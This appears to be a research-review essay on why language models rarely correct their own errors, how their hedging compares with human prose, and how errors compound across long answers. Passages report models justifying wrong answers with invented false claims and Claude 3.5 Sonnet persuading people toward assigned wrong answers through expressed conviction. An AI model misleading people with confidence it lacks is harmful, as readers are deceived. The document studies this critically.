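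Suppose the author in this example always either asserts or denies the claim. A model imitating this author will write the assertion 34% of the time and the denial 66% of the time. If it then updates on what it wrote, its average confidence in its own statement will be 90%. But if the original probability of 0.3 was well calibrated, the statement will be right only 0.34 × 0.3 + 0.66 × 0.7 ≈ 56% of the time.

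A commenter on the post objected that the professor might be promoting a method they had invented. nostalgebraist conceded that the example was flawed but stood by the point behind it. The objection does show how much the result depends on the author's reliability. With 0.6 and 0.4 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, the probability rises only from 0.3 to 0.39. The argument therefore produces extreme confidence only with premise 5 or something like it.

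Premise 3 also needs a qualification, which nostalgebraist makes in a footnote. A model's own text gives it no information from outside, but it can store intermediate results that the model uses when producing later tokens. For example, a model can work out 17 × 24 by first writing "340 + 68".

### An earlier, formal version

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) had already described this mistake in *Shaking the foundations* and called it self-delusion. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is, so in its training data the opened box always contains the prize. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, treats the choice as though the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

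Their remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, something the model set rather than observed. In the notation of causal inference, where θ is the location of the prize and a is the choice,

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

so choosing a box leaves beliefs about the prize unchanged. They also simulated a gambling machine with five arms, one of which paid out more often than the rest. In two of three runs in which the model treated its past choices as evidence, it mostly kept to a wrong arm. In all three runs in which it treated them as interventions, it came to favour the best one. Six runs illustrate the argument but hardly test it.

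Ortega and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots, where the user's words are evidence and the model's words are interventions. A chatbot's input labels which is which, so a model could learn to treat them differently. In their analysis, this requires training in which the model produces its own text and then learns what an expert would have written at that point. They also say that mistaking the model's own words for evidence hardly matters when the rest of the input is informative enough. The effect should be worst when the user has supplied little information and the model knows little.

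### Why a coherent model can still fool itself

Bayesian statistics has a test that looks suited to detecting self-delusion. A rational reasoner's beliefs should have the martingale property, which means that the expected future belief equals the current one, so a reasoner who expects to become more confident in a claim should already be more confident in it.

But the self-deluding model in the worked example passes, because its errors cancel across runs. It moves to 0.79 in 34% of runs and to about 0.05 in the other 66%, so the average is still 0.3 even though the model is far too confident in each run.

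Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test in *From Drift to Coherence* by having Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The model became more consistent, but this doesn't show that it stopped treating its answers as evidence. Kim and colleagues suggest that the probabilities may settle because earlier answers inform later ones.

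*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) reports a different failure. It measures how strongly a model's starting belief predicts the change in that belief during reasoning. In forecasting, debates about values and reviews of academic papers, models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Self-delusion alone would not produce this pattern if the software samples at the model's own probabilities. At a temperature near zero, however, it would, because the model in the example would write the denial every time and always move from 0.3 to 0.05. A habit of defending the opening view would also explain the pattern. Another language model judged the beliefs from the wording, so the result concerns expressed confidence and may not reflect internal confidence.

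### Finished prose and the limits of trainers' knowledge

Another commenter asked whether the argument came down to something simpler, that models rarely correct themselves because instruction tuning steers them towards good published writing, which rarely contains corrections. This explanation relies only on writers deleting their mistakes before anyone reads them, and doesn't require the model to come to believe what it has written. The model could give a claim a probability of 0.3 and still be unlikely to produce "Actually, that is wrong", because such sentences are rare in its training text.

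Tsui (2025) found evidence for this in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measuring how often the model still reached the right answer. The blind spot, which is the proportion of this accuracy lost when the error moves into the model's reply, averaged 64.5% across 14 models that do not write reasoning traces. Several instruction-tuning datasets contain almost no correction markers.

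A further explanation is that the people who write training examples may not know what the model knows. Knowing the answers is enough to teach a model to answer correctly, but to teach it to say "I don't know" at the right times, trainers must also find out what it knows, which is harder. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Leo Gao, 2021) makes a related point about any system that imitates people who may know more than it does. If a trainer writes "The Stanley Cup is an ice hockey trophy" for a model that has never learned this, the model practices stating things it doesn't know. nostalgebraist accepts this as a separate cause and suggests collecting the model's answers first, seeing which are wrong or inconsistent, and training it to be more cautious on those. This would still leave any incentive to guess that comes from how developers score answers.

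### What o1's working implies

Other commenters on the post were more hopeful. One listed research on calibrating models after their main training and expected the problem to lessen. Another quoted reasoning that OpenAI had published from o1, an early reasoning model. While solving a mathematics problem, o1 begins a sentence that needs the degree of some expression, trails off, and continues with "Let me compute the degree of". A model imitating a confident document would have filled in a number. o1 had not yet stated anything false, so this is closer to a speaker breaking off before a doubtful word than to a retraction, but such behaviour should still be rare if the argument is right.

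Premise 1 may fail for reasoning models. A reasoning model earns rewards in training by using working it wrote itself, so it learns partly from its own text and gets less reward when it relies on its own bad guesses. Premise 6 may also fail, because a reasoning trace may include false starts, unlike an expert's finished prose.

Tsui's results for two distilled models help to separate these possibilities. These models were trained to imitate reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, so the traces came from outside, as premise 1 says. Their blind spots were still 84% smaller on average than those of comparable instruction-tuned Llama models. Premise 1 can therefore hold while the reluctance to correct largely disappears, which makes premise 6 the better candidate. Premise 5 may weaken too, since a model trained on many traces has also learned that authors are often wrong partway through their working.

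### A spectral theory of uncorrected errors

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical explanation of Tsui's blind spot that does not involve authors or evidence. They treat the model's hidden state hₜ, the long list of numbers it computes at each step, as a function of the previous state. The matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ describes how a small change in one state alters the next. Multiplying these matrices over T steps gives an error-propagation operator, F, whose spectral radius ρ is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, repeatedly multiplying by F shrinks any small change toward zero. If ρ is 1 or more, some changes persist or grow.

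Petrova and Vejsiu assume that the matrices are bounded, that each state equals the previous one plus a smooth correction, and that no two eigenvalues tie for largest. Their main theorem is that a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ ≥ 1.

The part about changes shrinking or persisting is standard linear algebra, but the claim that the model therefore fails to notice the error is only asserted. According to the proof, an error that does not fade makes the model at least as confident in the wrong continuation as in the right one, "so the model cannot detect" it. The definitions don't imply this, and the opposite is at least as plausible, since later computation can use a lasting trace of the error in the hidden state but has nothing to prompt a retraction once the error's effects have vanished.

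The theory also doesn't explain why a model corrects the same error when a user makes it. In the proof, a user's error enters as a fixed token and the model's own error as a disturbance of the hidden state. But Tsui inserted both errors as fixed tokens, and only the speaker label differed.

The condition is a weak account even of how errors grow. The spectral radius describes what happens when the same matrix acts many times, but a model produces a text once. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, yet it can turn a change of length 1 into one of length about 10 on its first use. Models of this kind also use all the earlier tokens at each step, so each state depends on more than the previous one.

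A second theorem concerns correction markers such as "Wait", which Tsui found reduced the blind spot by 89% when added after an error. Petrova and Vejsiu state that a marker works only if the relative size of its effect on the hidden state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). By their first theorem, a model has a blind spot only when ρ ≥ 1. But at those values the threshold is zero or negative, so any marker with an effect exceeds it, and they call the condition vacuous there. They explain the success of "Wait" using ρ = 0.95, a value at which their first theorem predicts no blind spot.

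Their experiments are not good evidence for the theory. Two instruction-tuned models had spectral radii above 1 and blind spots of more than 60%, while two reasoning models had radii below 1 and blind spots of 10% or less. The two pairs were trained differently, so many other quantities would separate them equally well. The figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives 64.5% as the uncorrected rate across its four models, but its figures for the individual models average 36%. The 64.5% matches Tsui's average for 14 models.

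### Where the explanations differ

The remaining explanations make different predictions about what happens after a model writes something false:

| Explanation | Internal confidence in the false claim | If the same claim comes from someone else | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model takes its own text as evidence | Rises | Rises as much, if the other author seems equally reliable | Feedback on the model's own text |
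| Finished prose omits corrections | Stays the same | The model corrects it more readily | Examples of writers correcting themselves |
| Trainers do not know what the model knows | Stays the same | No clear prediction | Examples matched to what the model knows |

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested the first two predictions in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer. In some trials they showed it its first answer, and in others they replaced that answer with "xx". They measured confidence from token probabilities. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 and cut the rate of changed answers from 33% to 13%, although the answer contained no new information.

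That favours the idea that models treat their own text as evidence. But when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, the effect disappeared. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) likewise found that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. So models distinguish their own text from others' and trust their own more. nostalgebraist's argument is consistent with this only if the model assumes that it is an expert and that the user or the other model is less expert.

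The rise in Gemma's confidence may also partly reflect consistency. The reader of the professor's document inferred both that the professor would repeat the claim and that the claim was true. A higher probability of repeating an answer could reflect only the first inference. Kumaran and colleagues favour a drive for self-consistency as the explanation. Asking the model about the consequences of its answer, instead of asking for the answer again, would better test whether it had come to treat the claim as true.

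Asking a model to write as a student thinking aloud would be less informative. If it corrected itself more often, that could be because students are less reliable than experts or because transcripts of students contain more corrections.

One study has partly tested Ortega and colleagues' prediction that the effect should shrink when the input is informative. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma a list of 400 invented cities with their latitudes, so every answer was in the prompt. Seeing its own first answer still made Gemma about as reluctant to change it as before. But Gemma got only 76% of these questions right, so it was evidently still unsure of many answers even with the list.

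## How often human and model prose expresses doubt

If models take their own text as evidence, or imitate confident experts, their prose should contain fewer hedges than people's. Researchers can check this by counting the hedges in human and model writing of the same kind.

Four studies compare in some detail how often human and model prose expresses doubt. *Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) and *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023) compared student essays with essays from ChatGPT. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Brown and colleagues, 2024) covered six kinds of text, including news, fiction and podcasts. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) used long argumentative essays of the sort magazines publish.

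| Study | Human texts | Models and instructions | Counting | Model texts compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Hyland | 145 essays by British students | GPT-4, 145 essays; told to write persuasively as an expert in academic writing | Word list, every match checked by hand | 65% fewer hedges, 69% fewer boosters |
| Herbold and colleagues | 90 essays by school students writing in a second language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 90 essays each; asked for about 200 words on the topic | Software | Fewer modal verbs and epistemic markers |
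| Reinhart and colleagues | 8,290 texts of six kinds | GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four Llama 3 models; asked to continue each text | Software | Instruction-tuned models: 33–50% fewer "hedges", 4–44% more possibility verbs |
| Bakhshi | 75 expert and 75 non-expert essays | Four recent models, 75 essays in all; told to engage honestly with uncertainty | A language model | Twice as much vague hesitancy; other markers between the two human groups |

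### Student essays

The widest gap is in Jiang and Hyland's comparison of student and GPT-4 essays. The students used 21.25 hedges per 1,000 words and GPT-4 used 7.46. But GPT-4 also used fewer boosters, such as "undoubtedly" (3.05 against 9.88), so hedges made up a similar share of epistemic markers in both sets of essays, 71% for GPT-4 and 68% for the students. GPT-4 made more statements with no marker at all, which readers tend to take as confident.

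Part of the gap comes from the word "would", which accounts for 599 of the students' 1,659 hedges but only 18 of GPT-4's 543. "Would" can soften a claim, as in "I would say", but it also ordinarily describes imagined situations, such as what would happen if Parliament banned boxing, one of the essay topics. Jiang and Hyland checked every match by hand, and their separate codings of a 10% sample agreed 96% of the time, so they presumably removed the clearest mistakes. Without "would", the students' rate falls to 13.6 and GPT-4's to 7.2, which reduces the difference from nearly threefold to a little less than twofold.

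The difference is much bigger for the words that express doubt most directly. The students wrote "perhaps", "probably", "possibly" or "maybe" 86 times, while GPT-4 used them six times in almost as much text. GPT-4's most common hedge was "often", which limits how general a claim is but indicates little about how sure the writer is.

GPT-4 also avoided the first person. The students used "I" 243 times and GPT-4 used it once, which largely rules out phrases like "I think" and "in my opinion". (Jiang and Hyland's choice to count "think" and "believe" as boosters is debatable, but counting them as hedges would slightly widen the gap in hedges.) *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that a language model also removed the first-person voice when it edited people's essays.

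Models use phrases like "I think" less often than people do, even when impersonating a particular person. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* compared answers from speakers on the BBC debate programme *Question Time* with answers from models impersonating them. Markers like "I think" were far more frequent in the real answers (r = 0.87, a large effect), while the use of modal verbs such as "should" and "must" did not differ significantly. Some of the difference in markers may be because the people were speaking and the models were generating text.

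The prompt may have affected the essay comparison, because Jiang and Hyland told GPT-4 to be an expert and to be persuasive, and experts may hedge less than students. Jiang and Hyland report that the students used far more markers of stance than published research articles do, and suggest that inexperienced writers may overload their essays with them. But GPT-4 used significantly fewer than the research articles too, so it was not just matching the habits of published scholars.

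Herbold and colleagues gave ChatGPT a topic and a length but no role, and its essays again contained fewer epistemic markers than the students' essays. The students had posted drafts on a website where native speakers comment on essays, so the human writing was neither expert nor edited. Secondary-school teachers rated ChatGPT's essays higher on every criterion, which suggests that its lack of epistemic markers did little to lower their ratings. In *Rhetorical distinctions*, Jiang and Hyland (2025) also found fewer hedges and boosters in ChatGPT's essays than in those of British university students.

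### Hedges in other kinds of writing

Reinhart and colleagues cut each human text into two pieces of about 500 words. They gave a model the first piece, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author had actually written next. Software then counted 66 features of grammar and vocabulary. Four of them bear on doubt and certainty, and the model figures below are percentages of the human rate:

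| Feature | Human rate per 1,000 tokens | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3 70B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges ("almost", "something like") | 1.3 | 63% | 67% | 92% |
| Possibility verbs ("can", "may", "might", "could") | 5.7 | 104% | 116% | 99% |
| "Seem" and "appear" | 0.7 | 179% | 128% | 105% |
| Amplifiers ("absolutely", "extremely") | 2.1 | 46% | 45% | 85% |

If the first three rows all count as hedging, GPT-4o hedges no less than people do, at 8.0 per 1,000 tokens compared with 7.7 in the human texts. Its rate is about a third lower in the first row alone, but the examples in that row are approximators, which are rare and need not express doubt.

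The broader definition has a problem too, because "can" usually expresses ability or permission. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025), a survey of 44 studies, reports that model text contains fewer instances of "would", "might" and "could" than human text and more of "can". GPT-4o could therefore use fewer of the verbs that express doubt than people do, even though its total for possibility verbs looks ordinary. Reinhart and colleagues give no separate figures for the four verbs.

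The results for amplifiers are clearer. Instruction-tuned models used them 40% to 63% as often as people did, which fits the shortage of boosters in the essays Jiang and Hyland studied. The base models were closer to the human rate on all four features, so the later stages of training probably caused much of the difference.

Asking a model to continue a human text may make its writing look more human. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, object that 500 words of a novel, for example, already contain the style the model is supposed to produce. They instead described a situation to the model, such as taking part in an online forum for short stories. They tested seven open models on conversation, academic writing, instructions, stories and news. They then measured how far each model's texts were from human ones across 67 features, using the distance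 between two samples of human writing as the baseline. All the models deviated from this baseline, and which model came closest depended on the kind of text. Their measure does not isolate hedging, but their objection suggests that Reinhart and colleagues may have underestimated the differences that ordinary users see.

### Doubt that gives no reason

Word lists treat all hedges alike. Bakhshi instead asks whether an expression of doubt tells the reader anything, and separates two groups:

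- **Genuine markers** tie a claim to some evidence or to a definite degree of strength. They include modal verbs ("might"), adverbs ("probably"), restrictions ("judging by the biopsy results") and verbs of evidence ("the record suggests").
- **Performed hesitancy** sounds cautious but does not identify what is uncertain. Bakhshi's examples are stock phrases about complexity, such as "deeply nuanced", and gestures such as "It depends on how one defines causation".

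The expert essays came from publications such as *Aeon*, *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian*, and the non-expert ones from *Real Life Magazine* and the blogging site Medium. All predate ChatGPT. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the other 75, each in answer to a question drawn from one of the expert essays. A language model then labelled every sentence.

The models' essays contained 11.4 performed markers per 100 sentences, compared with 5.7 in the experts' essays and 5.8 in the non-experts'. For genuine markers, the figures were 24.2, 28.3 and 18.2. In total, the models used about as many markers as the experts (35.6 against 34.0), a very different result from Jiang and Hyland's. But about a third of the models' markers were performed, compared with a sixth of the experts'.

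The instructions could have produced much of this difference. Bakhshi told the models to write about 1,500 words, take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". The human authors had no such instructions. Bakhshi thinks the last instruction probably increased the genuine markers and reduced the performed ones, making the measured difference smaller than the real one. But it could just as well have increased the performed markers and exaggerated the difference. When a model is told to discuss uncertainty but has nothing specific to be uncertain about, the easiest way to comply is to say that the answer depends on one's definitions.

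Bakhshi's figures give some support to this second reading. Stock phrases about complexity averaged 7.3 per model essay and 4.6 per expert essay, a fairly modest difference. Given the essays' average lengths, that leaves roughly four or five "it depends" remarks per model essay and fewer than one per expert essay, though these are estimates because they combine averages. More than half of the excess therefore comes from the type of remark that the instruction seems most likely to elicit. Running the same questions without the instruction would settle the point, but Bakhshi reports no such run.

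Editing is a less convincing explanation. A magazine editor might well cut "this is a deeply nuanced question", but anyone can publish on Medium without an editor, and the non-experts' rate of performed hesitancy was almost the same as the experts'.

The labels are a more serious weakness. Bakhshi did not check them against human coders, and the line between the two groups is hard to draw. "It depends on how one defines causation" is empty if the essay then moves on but useful if the next sentence gives two definitions, which a labeller judging one sentence at a time could easily miss. The word "genuine" is also misleading, because a model can write "probably" without estimating anything, and Bakhshi's genuine markers include "certainly" and "clearly", which express confidence rather than doubt.

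Bakhshi combines the two densities into a score that is meant to show which kind of marker predominates:

γ = ε_g / (ε_p + 1)

where ε_g is the number of genuine markers per sentence and ε_p the number of performed ones. Bakhshi adds 1 in a similar formula to avoid dividing by zero, but here it swamps ε_p, which is only about 0.1, so that γ is little more than the density of genuine markers. It puts the non-experts last (0.17) and the models in the middle (0.22). Dividing one average by the other gives 5.0 genuine markers per performed one for the experts, 3.1 for the non-experts and 2.1 for the models. This simpler ratio supports Bakhshi's main claim better than the published score does.

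Bakhshi also counted a figure of speech that resembles self-repair, in which a writer corrects a phrase in mid-argument with words like "or rather". Models used it less often than people did, at 0.17 times per essay, compared with 0.40 for experts and 0.45 for non-experts. Such corrections are deliberate, so they are not evidence that the writer caught an error while writing.

### Why the counts disagree

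Rates of hedging vary widely across human writing. *SciZoom* (2026) found 1.88 hedges per 1,000 words in abstracts of machine-learning papers from before language models came into wide use, less than a tenth of the rate in Jiang and Hyland's student essays. Abstracts are short, edited and mostly about results, and *SciZoom* counted only ten words, while Jiang and Hyland searched for a much longer list. Whether a model hedges more or less than people do depends heavily on which human texts it is compared with.

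In *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), models use the emphatic correction "not X but Y" about 2.2 times as often as people in speeches, but only about 0.2 times as often in informal questions and answers. A plain average of these ratios is 1.2, which would suggest that models use the correction almost as often as people do. The paper instead averages the absolute value of each ratio's logarithm, so that overuse and underuse don't cancel out. The ratio for speeches is doubtful because the human speeches date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The ratio for questions and answers is more reliable because the human examples are contemporary.

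Prompts also matter, but few researchers have varied them. Of the 44 studies that Terčon and Dobrovoljc surveyed, only nine used more than one prompt. Forty looked at English, and 25 used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, so summaries of this literature can make old results look current. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) examines text from newer models such as GPT-5 Mini, but it cites Herbold and colleagues for the finding that people use more epistemic constructions than models do. It also lists "should" and "must" as epistemic constructions, although they often express obligation.

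Bakhshi's essays do not establish that newer models have caught up with expert writers in how much they hedge, because Bakhshi's models had an instruction that GPT-4 lacked in the earlier studies, and Bakhshi counted different things. Bakhshi also found no significant differences among the four newer models, but with between 12 and 31 essays from each, the study could have detected only large ones.

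People's writing may be changing too. *SciZoom* reports that hedges in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8%, to 1.45 per 1,000 words, after language models came into wide use, and describes this as consistent with models removing hedges from researchers' drafts. The abstracts don't show which researchers used a model, so a change in the field's conventions could also explain the decline. Comparisons with human text written after 2022 are harder to interpret because the writers may have used models, so Bakhshi and Nieth and colleagues used only earlier writing.

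### Sounding unsure and being unsure

Counts like these show differences in wording, but they are weak evidence of how sure the writer was. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while chatting with a persuader, either a person paid for success or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the experimenters randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the human persuaders 59.9%. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. After analyzing the messages, Liu and colleagues suggested that Claude succeeded because it expressed more conviction. That conviction can't have reflected which answer Claude thought was right, since the answers it argued for were assigned at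 random.

An instruction to write persuasively or take a clear position has a similar but weaker effect. Student essays are written under the same kind of pressure, since a student arguing against fox hunting may drop a "perhaps" to get a better mark, or add one because a tutor likes caution. None of the four main studies asked the human authors how sure they were, or put the same question to a model repeatedly to see whether its answer changed. They therefore can't show whether GPT-4 is uncertain when it leaves out "probably".

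## How confidence and error change from the start of a text to its end

An average over a whole text doesn't show where the doubt appears. An essay with ten hedges in its introduction has the same average as one of the same length with ten hedges spread evenly. But if most of the first essay's mistakes come near the end, its hedges warn readers about the wrong part. To check for this, a researcher needs three measurements at each point in a text: how often the claims are wrong, how much uncertainty the model's token probabilities indicate, and how much doubt the wording expresses.

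No published study appears to have measured errors, token probabilities and wording on the same text. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the first two together but did not examine wording. Comparing how the three change over a text therefore mostly means comparing different models doing different tasks.

### Errors by position

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The longest summaries were about 2,000 words long. Software split each summary into small factual claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 by how strongly the best-matching passage of the source supported it.

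When Llama 3.1 8B wrote long summaries of Wikipedia articles, the average score fell with each fifth of the summary, from 0.75 to 0.71, 0.69, 0.67 and finally 0.62. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini showed a similar decline, and Llama's scores also fell on scientific papers and government reports. Mistral 7B was the exception, scoring 0.80 in the first fifth and 0.82 in the last, so producing text one token at a time does not always cause a decline.

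Scores for human summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while scores for Llama's summaries of the same articles dropped below 0.6. Yang and colleagues conclude that the decline is not inherent in summarising. But these human summaries are short lists of highlights, and a long model summary is more likely to close with a general statement about the whole document. Such a statement draws on many passages and matches no single one well, so some of the low scores at the end may come from vague statements rather than false ones.

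One proposed explanation is that a model relies more on its own text, and less on the source, as its summary grows. Llama placed nearly four times as much attention weight on the last sentence of its summary as on the first or middle one, while Mistral weighted them about equally. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause. An experiment that changed Llama's method gives somewhat better evidence. When Llama summarised a document in pieces and then merged the results, the gap between the last fifth and the rest shrank from 10 points to 2.

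Chakrabarti found a rise in errors within answers that models wrote from memory. Eleven models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families answered open-ended questions without first writing reasoning traces, and Claude checked each claim by searching the web. The table shows the results for five Qwen3 models on one of the three question sets. Its last column is approximate because it combines two separate estimates.

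| Model | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Implied rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 153% | 28% |

The larger models in this table are more accurate at both the start and the end of a text. Error rates rise by between 15 and 23 percentage points for all five models. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable because their error rates rise by a larger percentage, but the 32B model has the largest percentage increase because it starts from the lowest rate. According to these figures, a reader who judges a long answer by its opening will overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

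The rise could come from the order of the facts rather than from a problem that develops during the writing. People usually put the best-known facts first, and a model that does the same will leave obscure facts, which it is more likely to get wrong, until later. Chakrabarti's statistics account for differences in difficulty between topics, but not for this ordering within an answer. Another study, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), reports no systematic increase in false claims toward the end of model answers, though it had too few long answers for its significance tests.

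*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses structured tasks in which every part of a long answer has exactly one correct value. In one, the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G), so the last letter is no harder than the first. Across six tasks and more than 50 models, accuracy was still higher early in the answer. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which compares items by position, so if a model skips one letter, most of the later ones count as wrong.

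In a more informative experiment, they changed letters that a model had already produced, making right ones wrong or wrong ones right, and had the model produce the next letter again. Adding errors made the next letter less likely to be correct, and removing them had a smaller, opposite effect. Errors anywhere in the earlier text had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters. Length also reduced accuracy on its own, but 95% of that reduction came within the first 67 letters.

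So the errors themselves cause more errors, at least in this task. The reason may be fairly specific to copying. A model probably uses the letters it has already produced to find its place in the input, so wrong letters would make it lose its place. This wouldn't happen when a model writes a biography, because it isn't following an input letter by letter.

### Snowballing

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) is the best-known account of one error leading to others in prose, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Zhang, Press and colleagues tested ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions they had written. The questions asked whether a number is prime, whether there was ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given university, and whether a list of flights connects two cities.

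When asked yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, ChatGPT and GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. A model that answers such a question in its first word is partly guessing. Only 40% of ChatGPT's answers and 17% of GPT-4's were right. After a wrong answer, the models always went on to justify it. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). In a new conversation, it said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

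Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballing" for when a model supports an early mistake with further false claims that it can recognise as false elsewhere. When they asked the models about these false claims separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% and GPT-4 rejected 87%. However, the correct answer was always "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" to verification questions would also have scored well.

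Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the errors. Both answered all the senator questions correctly, and got at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. Reasoning models are trained to work this way, so they should make this kind of error much less often. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly, though, its reasoning nearly always included a claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

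Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tried a version of the experiment on newer models, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. They collected 111 answers in which a model responded to an obscure factual question with a wrong fact and then elaborated on it. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, replaced that fact with a different one, and had the model continue.

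When the correct fact replaced the wrong one, the share of answers containing a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well. Among the answers where both versions could be compared, 55% had no later errors after the correct fact and 61% had none after the second wrong one, a difference well within chance. When Sadi and colleagues asked each question by itself, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly.

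In these cases the models did not know the answer, so they could not have recognised their mistake. The first wrong fact still affected what came next, but the size of that effect is hard to judge because the researchers had picked answers that went on to build on a mistake. Almost any change to the text was therefore likely to produce fewer errors than the originals. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have invented some of the later claims independently of the first error. A closer test of snowballing would use questions that the newer models can answer correctly when asked directly.

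In the long answers Chakrabarti studied, unsupported claims also tend to follow one another. For Qwen3-8B, a claim was 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was too. For the 0.6B model, the ratio was only 1.08. These comparisons used only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, so topics the model had no information about can't explain the pattern, but an obscure episode with several wrong details within an answer could still contribute to it.

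Chakrabarti also tried to show causation by using a stronger model to adjust a weaker model's token probabilities once the weaker model's answer had begun to go wrong. The adjustment made the weaker model less likely to choose tokens on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. But a token to which a weak model gives a high probability and a strong model a low one is often wrong, so the stronger model's knowledge may account for much of the improvement.

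Evidence from longer tasks is thinner. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) examined systems that search the web over many steps and then write a report. In Google's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of the errors that later errors built on came in the first third of the work. That figure alone is weak evidence of snowballing, because early errors have more steps after them that could build on them. If errors were spread evenly and any error could depend on any earlier one, the earlier error in a random pair would fall in the first third about 56% of the time.

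*HalluHard* (2026) counted how many of the wrong references in a model's first reply appeared again later in the conversation. GPT-5 repeated 16 of 299, and GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166. With thinking turned on, GPT-5 repeated 21 of 223, and GPT-5.2 repeated 19 of 152. Most wrong references did not appear again, but the follow-up questions may not have given the models any reason to cite them.

### Uncertainty from token to token

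Two measures describe how uncertain a model is at a given point in a text. Surprisal measures how unexpected the token that actually came next was:

surprisal = −log₂ p(token)

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities were before any token was chosen:

entropy = −Σᵥ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Take again the invented probabilities of 0.80 for "hockey", 0.15 for "basketball" and 0.05 for "lacrosse". The entropy is 0.88 bits whichever word follows. The surprisal is 0.32 bits if the word is "hockey" and 4.32 bits if it is "lacrosse".

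Researchers who build detectors for machine-written text have compared these measures in human and model writing. They usually can't see the probabilities of the model that wrote a text, so they run the text through another model and use its probabilities instead. Their results measure how predictable the text is to that second model, which may differ from how uncertain the author was.

Venkatraman, Uchendu and Lee (2023), in *GPT-who*, used GPT-2 XL, an old and fairly small model, to measure how much surprisal varied within each text. It generally varied more in human texts than in model texts, and human texts also differed more from one another. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, report instead that text from instructed models fluctuates more than human text. Both papers start from the psycholinguistic idea that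 people try to spread information evenly over what they say.

The two results can both be right because the measurements differ. Wang and colleagues measured how far each peak in entropy rises above the dips on either side of it. They added up these heights, then divided the total by the length of the text and by its average entropy. In an invented example, the heights come to 1.5 bits per token in a human text whose average entropy is 3 bits, and 0.8 bits per token in a model text whose average is 1 bit. The model text scores higher, 0.8 against 0.5, even though its swings are smaller.

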